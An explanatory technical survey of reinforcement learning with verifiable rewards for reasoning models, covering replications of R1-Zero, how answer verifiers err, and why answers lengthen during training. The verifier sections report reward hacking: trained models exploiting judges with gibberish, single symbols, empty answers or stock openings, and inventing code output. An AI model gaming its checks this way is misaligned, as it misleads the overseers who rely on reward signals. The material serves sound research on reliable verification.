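The training set contained 129,000 problems in mathematics and reasoning, some of them generated by programs, and excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions. A language model then attempted the problems, and those it never solved or solved too often were removed. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format. The base model already used the requested tags in many of its answers. Because the grading program looked for the answer between the tags, the correctness reward was enough to teach the model to use them in the rest.

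Each step used 128 questions with 64 rollouts per question. After 1,100 steps, Hu and colleagues picked about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. They trained on these alone for another 100 steps while lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

| Score (%) | DeepSeek's run | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
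| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |

The scores on the other two tests are as close as those on AIME, differing by three problems on MATH-500 and one question on GPQA Diamond. Hu and colleagues' model did about as well on GPQA Diamond even though they didn't train it on multiple-choice questions.

Open-Reasoner-Zero emphasises that it needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's steps. But each of its steps used 8,192 answers, while DeepSeek's used 512. Its 1,200 steps took 9.8 million answers, nearly twice as many as 10,000 of DeepSeek's steps. The simpler recipe matched DeepSeek's result, but it doesn't seem to have used less compute.

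A third run on this base model, in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used far fewer problems, about 8,000 from the harder levels of MATH. The model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 4.5% to 27.2%, and it reached 82.4% on MATH-500. The small problem set probably explains much of the gap to the other two runs. Hu and colleagues found that training on MATH's 7,500 training problems soon stopped helping, while larger and more varied sets kept raising the score. However, *SimpleRL-Zoo* also limited answers to 8,192 tokens during training, which may be too few for some AIME problems.

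All three results are far below what the same base model achieved through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 without any reinforcement learning. This is why many developers run reinforcement learning on their largest model first, then train smaller models on its answers. The strongest model can't be trained this way because there is no stronger model to copy.

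### Matching the problems to the model

Zeng and colleagues ran the same simple recipe on ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped their problems by difficulty into three sets of about 8,000 each. The easy set combined GSM8K with level 1 of MATH, the medium set covered MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered MATH levels 3 to 5.

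The best difficulty band depended on the model. Mistral-7B, which is weak at mathematics, did worse as its training problems got harder. On the hard band it almost never earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hard band and worst on the easy one. With suitable problems, all ten models improved, although the weakest gained mainly on easy tests. Mistral-7B rose from 21 to 75% on GSM8K but only from 4 to 16% on MATH-500. Some of these gains may come from learning to stop and state an answer properly, which weak base models often fail to do.

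These results follow from the fact that GRPO learns only from groups with both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and its *G* rollouts are independent, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If the model solves a problem 3% of the time, the chance of at least one correct rollout is 22% with 8 rollouts, 39% with 16 and 86% with 64. Hu and colleagues' final round used hard problems like this, so 64 rollouts per question was a sensible choice even though they used PPO. Zeng and colleagues saw a related effect with Mistral-Small-24B. Training became unstable with 1 or 4 rollouts per question, and accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher with 32 than with 8, though 32 rollouts take four times as much generation.

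Developers can filter problems before training, as Hu and colleagues did, or discard uninformative groups during training, as DAPO does. Filtering beforehand takes less compute, but the selection goes out of date as the model improves. The largest published run of this kind used a compromise, switching to harder problems partway through training.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary short solutions would give weak models a better start. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-Small-24B's scores at first but left it with lower scores after reinforcement learning. When the fine-tuning data was a general collection of instructions and answers, the final average over six mathematics tests fell from 49.6% without fine-tuning to 48.2% after 10 fine-tuning steps and 38.9% after 200. This is evidence against fine-tuning on short solutions in particular, since DeepSeek's cold start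 used long ones with the reflection and checking that reinforcement learning is supposed to strengthen.

### Ring-Zero and a trillion parameters

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a larger base model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The model has a trillion parameters, with 63 billion active for each token. The team used 320 Nvidia H200 processors and tested the model only on mathematics.

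Much of the first stage resembles R1-Zero. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question, gave one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, and applied a small KL penalty whose reference model changed every 400 steps. They used MiniMax's CISPO loss, which keeps unlikely tokens in the update. The length limit started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000, so the model did not spend its early training on very long failed answers. After 2,800 steps, they switched to harder problems. They estimate that about two thirds of the mathematics problems in their data can be solved within 4,000 tokens, and they found that too many easy problems stalled training.

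In later training, they also replaced the rule-based check with a language model that compares the answer with the reference, because answers to harder problems often have several valid forms. The reward is still a right-or-wrong score.

Three more stages followed. In self-distillation, Tang and colleagues had the trained model answer each question several times and kept the shortest correct answer. They then had the model identify and cut redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. As with R1, they kept the trained model's text but discarded its weights. A second round of reinforcement learning used a loss that did not favour longer answers. In a third round, they trained the model with three length limits, each with its own instruction, so that a user could choose how long it reasons.

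| Stage | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| Self-distillation | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| Third reinforcement learning, longest setting | 91.4 | 78.4 |

The third round improved accuracy only slightly but made shorter answers possible. On AIME 2026, the shortest setting scored 68.8% with an average of 2,353 tokens, and the middle setting scored 90.8% with 8,085. The longest setting used 20,817 tokens and scored less than one point higher than the middle one.

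Tang and colleagues call the model competitive with the leading ones, which is fair for AIME but generous for harder tests. The second-round model scored highest when they extended its context window, reaching 93.2% on AIME 2026 and 81.0% on HMMT. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 96.4% and 92.7%.

Hu and colleagues had the best results without a KL penalty, but when Tang and colleagues removed it from the first stage on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters, the reward eventually collapsed. The program that generated answers and the one that computed updates had assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. After self-distillation had reduced that gap, the trillion-parameter model trained well without the penalty. Whether a run needs the penalty may therefore depend on how closely the two programs' probabilities match and how strongly the loss raises the probability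 of unlikely tokens.

As DeepSeek had found, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for the smaller model. Its base model scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after reinforcement learning alone and 78.0% after fine-tuning on the larger model's answers.

### Mathematics beside code and agent tasks

DeepSeek-R1's training improved mathematics much more than software engineering. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about twice the score of DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can resolve real problems in existing software, R1 scored 49.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having very little reinforcement-learning data for software engineering.

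Later developers added that data, much of it as agent tasks. In an agent task, the model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model continues, sometimes for many turns. A test runs only at the end, to check whether the task succeeded. The reward can be the same 1 or 0 as in mathematics, but an attempt takes longer and needs a secure environment where the model can run code. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, built such environments for INTELLECT-3. According to the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, the company trained the open base model GLM-4.5-Air with supervised fine-tuning and then with large-scale reinforcement learning that included multi-turn agent tasks. It released its training software with the model.

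Microsoft AI (2026) tracked two kinds of reinforcement learning separately for its model MAI-Thinking-1. One focused on science and mathematics, with progress measured on the 2025 AIME and difficult programming problems. The other was mostly agent tasks with code, measured on SWE-bench Verified. Both were meant to run for thousands of steps, with each doubling of the effort adding a similar gain. Microsoft AI also rejects distillation as a starting point, arguing that a model acquires abilities faster by imitation but is then harder to steer. This objection is separate from the one about having no stronger model to copy, and the better scores of distilled models do not refute it.

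The number of attempts has grown along with the range of tasks. Reflection AI reports more than 100 million attempts for Beam, about 19 times the number of answers in the R1-Zero run. Many of Beam's attempts probably involved longer tasks than a mathematics problem.

Developers publish very different amounts of detail about such runs. In October 2026, Reflection AI released Beam's weights along with what it calls training recipes. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes these as code templates for fine-tuning the finished model. Outsiders can use them to train Beam further, but would need the original problems and rewards to repeat the run that produced it.

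The Allen Institute went much further with *Olmo 3* (2025), publishing the training data and intermediate versions of its models as well as the final weights. Researchers can therefore trace a chain of thought from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think back to the training text. The release also includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as R1-Zero was. Researchers can look up which mathematics problems and worked solutions were in that base model's training data, and test how they affect the results of reinforcement learning.

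## What the rule checks, and how it goes wrong

All these runs depend on a program that checks whether two pieces of text give the same answer. This is easy for whole numbers, such as the answers to AIME problems. Fractions, formulas and quantities with units are harder, because a model can write the right answer in a form the program does not recognise. The program can also accept a wrong answer, and training may then teach the model to produce similar answers.

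### From the boxed answer to the reward

Suppose a problem asks for the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 12 red and 24 blue balls, and the reference answer is 1/3. The model reasons for 2,000 tokens and ends with `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`, the typesetting code for 12/36 in a box. A typical verifier then works in four steps:

1. It finds the box and extracts `\frac{12}{36}`.
2. It parses this text into a mathematical expression, 12 divided by 36, and does the same with the reference.
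3. It subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. Here 12/36 − 1/3 = 0, so the two are equal.
4. It returns a reward of 1.

A verifier that only compares characters gives a reward of 0 to a correct solution that ends in `\frac{12}{36}` when the reference answer is `\frac{1}{3}`. If other rollouts reduced the fraction and earned 1, GRPO then lowers the probability of every token in the correct solution that didn't.

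Hu and colleagues check answers with Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses the model's answer and the reference answer and tests whether they are equivalent. Such libraries can also reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four common checkers rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. Each rewrite keeps the mathematical meaning, so every rejection is a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With its default settings, Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions like 12/36, but it rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only spacing or punctuation, for example by adding a full stop. Another checker tried a character match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It could not parse any of the unreduced fractions, so it gave no verdict on them.

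Real models add stray full stops less often than Xin did, so these percentages are not error rates in training. But two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the rewrites, so two teams using the same library can reward different answers.

The three-stage checker also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted any answer that was off by one, but only when the correct answer was at least 10,000, so the problem would not show up on AIME, where answers stop at 999.

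### Multiple choice, programs and proofs

A multiple-choice science question needs no parser, because the program only compares letters. DeepSeek's 22,000 such questions had four to eight options each, so random guessing earns the reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. With 16 rollouts per question, guessing among four options produces both right and wrong answers in 99% of groups (1 − 0.75¹⁶ − 0.25¹⁶), so even questions on which the model can only guess still change it during training.

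If a guessed answer is unrelated to the reasoning before it, the training updates to that reasoning cancel on average and only add noise. Partial knowledge is a bigger problem. A model that rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two is right half the time, and each correct guess earns the same reward as a full solution. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because they found them hard to evaluate with a simple rule.

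For code, the check depends on the quality of the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made tests for 7,655 competition problems whose original tests were not public. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek used known correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then kept the tests that caught known incorrect ones. Even tests written by people miss mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

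A proof has no final value to compare, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. DeepSeek excluded proofs for this reason, as did Hu and colleagues. In later work, models write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The check is reliable for the theorem as stated in Lean, but a person or a model must first translate the problem into that statement. If the translation is wrong, a model can earn a reward for a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite a report by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman of 4,833 faults in five Lean benchmarks, including empty statements that are trivial to prove and others that are impossible to prove.

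Lean can also check ordinary answers. JURY-RL, a method also in the survey, takes the most common answer among the rollouts, translates it into a Lean statement and looks for a proof. About 15% of the answers that passed this check were wrong. Training with the check still worked about as well as training on reference answers, with average scores of 35.4 and 35.6 respectively in one comparison.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) has models produce counterexamples, which are easier to check than proofs. A language model wrote a separate checking program for each theorem. One of the researchers judged 177 answers by hand and found that the programs had been right about 173 of them.

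### How often verifiers are wrong

Rules for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models used as judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collect these measurements:

| Checker | Tested on | Right answers rejected (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 16.2 | 33.6 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers that include deliberately corrupted ones | 39.2 | 2.0 |

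The reward model is an exception to the pattern, so the type of checker alone does not settle which way it errs.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these agreed closely with people's. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers, partly because rules handle units badly and may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The rules also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A verifier that works well at the start of training may therefore become less accurate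 as the model improves.

### What the errors do to training

Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and *b* the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

If the errors are random, subtracting the group average scales the learning signal by J, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale again. In the table, J on MATH-500 is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. When J is between 0 and 1, the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 training favours wrong answers.

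Models can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. The survey describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The Qwen result may be a poor guide to other models, since some Qwen models improve on this test even with random rewards. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

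Errors that depend on what the model writes can do far more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check correctly. They added one kind of error at a time to the check.

| Added error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
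| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Slower learning, as the model first drops the format |
| Accepting near misses | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepting any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64% |
| Accepting any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

With no added error, accuracy reached 85.6%. The word "Certainly" was harmless because the model only put it before an otherwise normal solution. But once every rollout gets a reward of 1, every advantage is 0 and learning stops. The word "python" led the model to write code it could not run and make up the output. The near-miss error is the same kind of error as Xin's checker accepting 10,001 for 10,000, although the tolerances differ.

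The rule's initial error rate is a poor predictor of damage, because a rare mistake becomes common once the model finds it. Mistakes the model can't exploit do much less damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhang in which incomplete tests for short programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

Rejecting correct answers also harms training. Xu and colleagues, in a study that the survey covers, found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Fixing such errors during training raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

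### Letting a language model check the answer

A model-based verifier reads the reference answer and the model's answer, often with the question, and decides whether the two answers agree. It can recognise equivalent wording that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate. Huang and colleagues used one only when the rule-based checker Math-Verify rejected an answer. With a small general-purpose model as the second check, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, up from 55.0% with rules alone. Training took about 26% longer, but extra training time with rules alone did not match that score.

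They then fine-tuned the second checker to judge answers. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the right ones that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong. But after about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Checking with rules first didn't prevent this, because every such answer the rules reject goes to the fine-tuned checker, which accepts it.

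Other judges have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of answers became just "Thought Process:". Five of ten runs by Li, Wu and Liu on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Larger judges are not reliably safer. Single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15% of the time.

Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict without writing reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, and the model trained with it reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for rules alone. They suggest that odd answers can mislead a judge while it is writing its reasoning, and that a direct verdict avoids this. xVerify also had different training data and twice as many parameters as the judge that failed, so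 the comparison does not show that the direct verdict caused the improvement.

### Reference answers from the web

The reference answer can be wrong, or too vague for a rule to use. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions and answers that software had extracted from web pages. They started with 462,000 questions. One model extracted a short answer from each reference answer, and a stronger model tried each question twice. They kept the 115,000 questions for which at least one attempt matched the short answer. Each training run used 30,000 questions.

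| Questions and verifier | MATH-500 (%) | TheoremQA (%) | MMLU-Pro sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.6 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| Unfiltered, rules | 45.4 | 25.9 | 35.1 |
| Unfiltered, language model | 47.9 | 26.2 | 40.4 |
| Filtered, rules | 48.6 | 28.1 | 41.4 |
| Filtered, language model | 47.9 | 26.9 | 41.4 |

On unfiltered questions, the model-based verifier did better because it could handle free-form references. After filtering, the rule-based verifier did at least as well on these three tests. The filter also removes questions that are too hard for the stronger model, including some with correct references. Training on noisy web data did not match training on clean mathematics problems on MATH-500, where a version trained only on MATH scored 59.4%. That version scored only 34.6% on the MMLU-Pro sample.

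A wrong reference does more harm when it matches a mistake the model often makes, because training then rewards that mistake. If the reference is wrong in an unusual way, hardly any rollout matches it, and the model learns little from the question. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, replaced references with the model's own wrong answers. The average score fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all. Correcting the update for known error rates did not help, but rechecking the references did.

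### DeepSeek's case against neural reward models

DeepSeek's reasons for using rules on reasoning problems form an argument with four premises:

1. A neural reward model contains systematic errors.
2. Large-scale reinforcement learning finds answers that exploit those errors, and the risk grows with more training.
3. Retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the run.
4. For reasoning problems, a rule can give a reliable score.

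DeepSeek concluded that it should use only rules for these problems. Its published evidence is a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

That run shows reward hacking, but it is weak evidence about checking answers, because its reward model scored helpfulness. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions, with DeepSeek-V3 choosing the better answer in each pair. The reward model had no reference answer to compare against, so there was little reason to expect its score to track success at programming. For R1, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare answers with references only to select fine-tuning examples. This is safer than using DeepSeek-V3 as a reward, because the model being trained does not get thousands of updates in which to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

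Later experiments better support the claim that training exploits a judge's errors, because the judges that accepted gibberish and empty answers had references. The experiments also support DeepSeek's concern about retraining. Li, Wu and Liu prevented the collapses by fine-tuning their judge on the phrases that had fooled it, but a new search found phrases that still fooled it 9 to 31% of the time.

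Rules are reliable for checking numbers and short formulas, but not for science answers, where a rule can reject half of the correct ones. Model-based checks have also worked in practice. Huang and colleagues' general-purpose judge and xVerify both beat rules alone without visible reward hacking, and Tang and colleagues used a language model to compare answers later in Ring-Zero's training. The lack of visible hacking may only mean that the model being trained was too weak to exploit the general-purpose judge. In separate tests, answers with a misleading opening fooled that judge 22% of the time.

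## Why answers grow longer during training

Answers usually get longer during training, even though a reward for correct answers contains no term for length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the average length of R1-Zero's answers rose steadily throughout training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. Later studies argue that the loss function can lengthen answers by itself, so some of the growth may not be evidence of better reasoning.

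Answers do not always grow longer, and a good explanation has to account for the runs in which they do not. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), two GRPO runs on mathematics ended with average answers of 652 and 831 tokens, although the limit was 10,240. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO.

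### Longer attempts that succeed

The simplest explanation is that on a hard problem, an attempt that checks its work or tries a second approach is more likely to succeed, so training reinforces it along with its extra length. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, worked out when this happens. An answer of |oᵢ| tokens contains |oᵢ| − 1 tokens at which the model continued and one at which it stopped. Raising the probability of the first kind makes longer answers more likely, and raising the probability of the stop token makes shorter ones more likely. If every token counts equally, as in DAPO, the net push on the length of a group of *G* answers is

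Σᵢ Aᵢ (|oᵢ| − 2) = Σᵢ Aᵢ |oᵢ| = G × σ × (average length of right answers − average length of wrong answers),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The 2 disappears because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, and the right ones average 3,000 tokens while the wrong ones average 2,000. The push is 8 × 0.433 × 1,000, or about +3,500. If the lengths are the other way round, it is −3,500. The calculation gives a direction and not an amount, because in the middle of a sentence the model had almost no chance of stopping anyway.

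On this account, GRPO lengthens answers only if right answers are longer than wrong answers to the same question. In published averages, right answers are shorter, but these averages mix easy and hard problems. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. Microsoft's Phi-4, which writes much shorter answers, averaged 529 and 1,107. A model writes short, correct answers to easy problems and long, wrong answers to hard ones, so longer attempts could still do better on each hard problem.

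An experiment with different training data supports this explanation. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images. Its answers became much shorter during training on questions about charts, diagrams and tables, but grew longer when the training data also included competition mathematics problems. The model and the loss were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute it to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics requires. However, harder problems also lead to more wrong answers, and some loss functions treat the length of wrong answers differently from that of right ones.

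### Dividing each answer's loss by its length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Liu and colleagues showed that this creates a length bias. In a group with 2 of 8 answers correct, every wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token receives −0.58 ÷ 500, or −0.00116, in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but only −0.000116 in one of 5,000 tokens. The update therefore penalises each token of the longer answer one-tenth as much, which makes long wrong answers more likely relative to short ones. Correct answers have a positive advantage, which raises each token more when the answer is short, so training makes short correct answers more likely relative to long ones.

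Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. The table uses a constant of 5,000 and shows the push on each token multiplied by 1,000. Only comparisons within a column matter, because the overall size of the updates can be adjusted separately.

| Answer | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1.16 | −0.05 |
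| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.116 | −0.05 |
| Right, 500 tokens | +3.46 | +0.15 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +0.346 | +0.15 |

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's accuracy, and its wrong answers were shorter. In both runs, reward and answer length at first rose together. When the reward levelled off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The same difference appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been given extra training on mathematical text. If the Llama model had been trained only with GRPO, its rising length and accuracy could have been mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning.

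The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues checked do, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. However, *VL Norm* (2025) finds that the variance of an answer's contribution to the update grows in proportion to its length, so without any adjustment for length, a few very long answers can make the update noisy. Its loss is designed to reduce this noise without adding a bias.

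Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more terms in its sum, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. This is true of the answer as a whole, which has the same total weight whatever its length, but each token in a longer answer still gets less weight. They instead explain the growth by the token that ends the answer. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, so the update makes stopping at that point less likely, while a right answer makes it more likely. However, the update for a wrong answer also lowers the probability of every earlier token, and each of those tokens continued the answer. Han and colleagues count both effects, so they find growth only when right answers are longer than wrong ones.

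### How much of the growth the division explains

The division cannot fully explain the longer answers, because length also rose under Dr. GRPO while the reward was improving. The correction mainly removed the later growth, which brought little extra reward.

There is also reason to expect a small effect in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers can cancel out. If a question has four answers, a right and a wrong one of 500 tokens and a right and a wrong one of 5,000, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then reinforces the short right answer exactly as strongly as it penalises the short wrong one, and the same holds for the long pair, so there is no net push towards either length. Liu, Yin and colleagues make this point more generally, calling the bias "not very significant" in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to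 each update. The cancellation may fail once an attempt has gone wrong, since the text that follows occurs mostly in wrong answers. That would fit the finding that the extra length is mostly in wrong answers.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) give the bias a larger role. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the model learned only from its right answers, length stayed roughly constant. When it also learned from its wrong answers, its right answers grew slightly, and its wrong answers first shrank and then grew a lot. They attribute this to giving every token equal credit while dividing by length. But they did not vary the division, so their result shows only that learning from wrong answers drives the growth. The growth may also have been useful, since the model solved 71% of the test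 problems when trained with GRPO, which uses both right and wrong answers, and 54% when trained on right answers alone.

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on only its wrong answers or only its right ones, with and without the division.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Points lost on AMC with an 8,192-token limit |
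|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, GRPO | 35.0 | 68.8 | 4.8 |
| Wrong answers, no length bias | 33.2 | 68.3 | 4.2 |
| Right answers, GRPO | 34.0 | 69.5 | 2.4 |
| Right answers, no length bias | 33.7 | 68.7 | 2.6 |

Before this training, the model scored 28.8% on AIME, so most of the gain remains without the bias. The last column is an indirect measure of length, because a model that writes longer answers should lose more points when a limit cuts them off. The limit lowers the score more after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones, and removing the division narrows this gap only from 2.4 points to 1.7. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from training on wrong answers itself rather than from the division.

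### Why the same division shortens answers in GSPO

The division has a stronger effect in GSPO, and in the opposite direction. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image-reading Qwen model with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings, its answers grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO.

One proposed explanation starts from GSPO's clipping, which drops whole answers from the update. Wrong answers drop out at the lower limit and right ones at the upper limit. The upper limit is 0.0025 from 1 and the lower is 0.002, so more wrong answers drop out. Right answers then dominate the update, and among them, dividing by length favours short ones. GRPO's clipping removes far fewer tokens, so right and wrong answers stay closer to balance.

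The correction, called LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length:

(1/G) Σᵢ min( sᵢ Aᵢ , clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) × |oᵢ|.

This works because sᵢ is a geometric mean. A change in one token's log-probability changes log sᵢ by 1/|oᵢ| of that amount, and the extra factor cancels the 1/|oᵢ|. Every token then has the same weight for a given advantage and ratio, whatever the length of its answer.

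| Base model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO (%) | AIME 2024, LUSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

The larger model also gained 17 points on AIME 2025. Here removing a length bias made answers longer and more accurate, whereas Dr. GRPO made them shorter at the same accuracy. Both results make sense if the direction in which the division distorts length depends on the balance of right and wrong answers. The claim that the effect is modest in GRPO has weaker support, because Liu, Yin and colleagues compared GRPO with GSPO rather than testing GRPO with and without the division.

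### PPO with λ below 1

PPO can favour long wrong answers for a related reason. With λ = 0.95, the weight of *D*, the difference between the reward and the value model's last prediction, shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end. In a long answer, these weights add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, regardless of length. If the program averages over the answer's *n* tokens, the average advantage is about

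D ÷ (n × (1 − λ)).

Suppose a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.5 and the value model predicted 0. The average advantage is −0.02 for an answer of 500 tokens and −0.002 for one of 5,000. The loss is the negative of this average, so it is smaller for longer wrong answers and for shorter right ones. Fatemi and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that the value model's predictions change little from one token to the next. With λ = 1, the main term does not depend on length, but errors in the predictions can add up over the answer. Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend λ below 1, contrary to the experience of DeepSeek and Open-Reasoner-Zero.

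Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as answers grew, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But the formula gives longer answers a smaller loss whatever caused the growth, so this correlation was to be expected. The update also cannot lengthen an answer that the model has already written. It can only change token probabilities, and with λ = 0.95 the penalty falls mostly on the last few dozen tokens. It is more likely that answers grow because the model learns to avoid its usual way of ending them.

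The proof also assumes that *D* has the same sign as the reward. This is reasonable for problems the model sometimes solves, but on problems it never solves, a good value model would soon learn to predict −0.5, and *D* would shrink to zero. This mechanism also cannot account for the best-known cases of growth, because R1-Zero used GRPO, which has no λ, and Open-Reasoner-Zero used λ = 1.

### The KL penalty as a brake

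PPO's KL penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer. If it averages 0.0001 per token, the total penalty is 0.05 for a 500-token answer and 0.5 for a 5,000-token answer, half the reward for being correct. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to long reasoning and offsets it with an explicit reward for length. Without that reward, the training produced long reasoning in some settings and failed in others.

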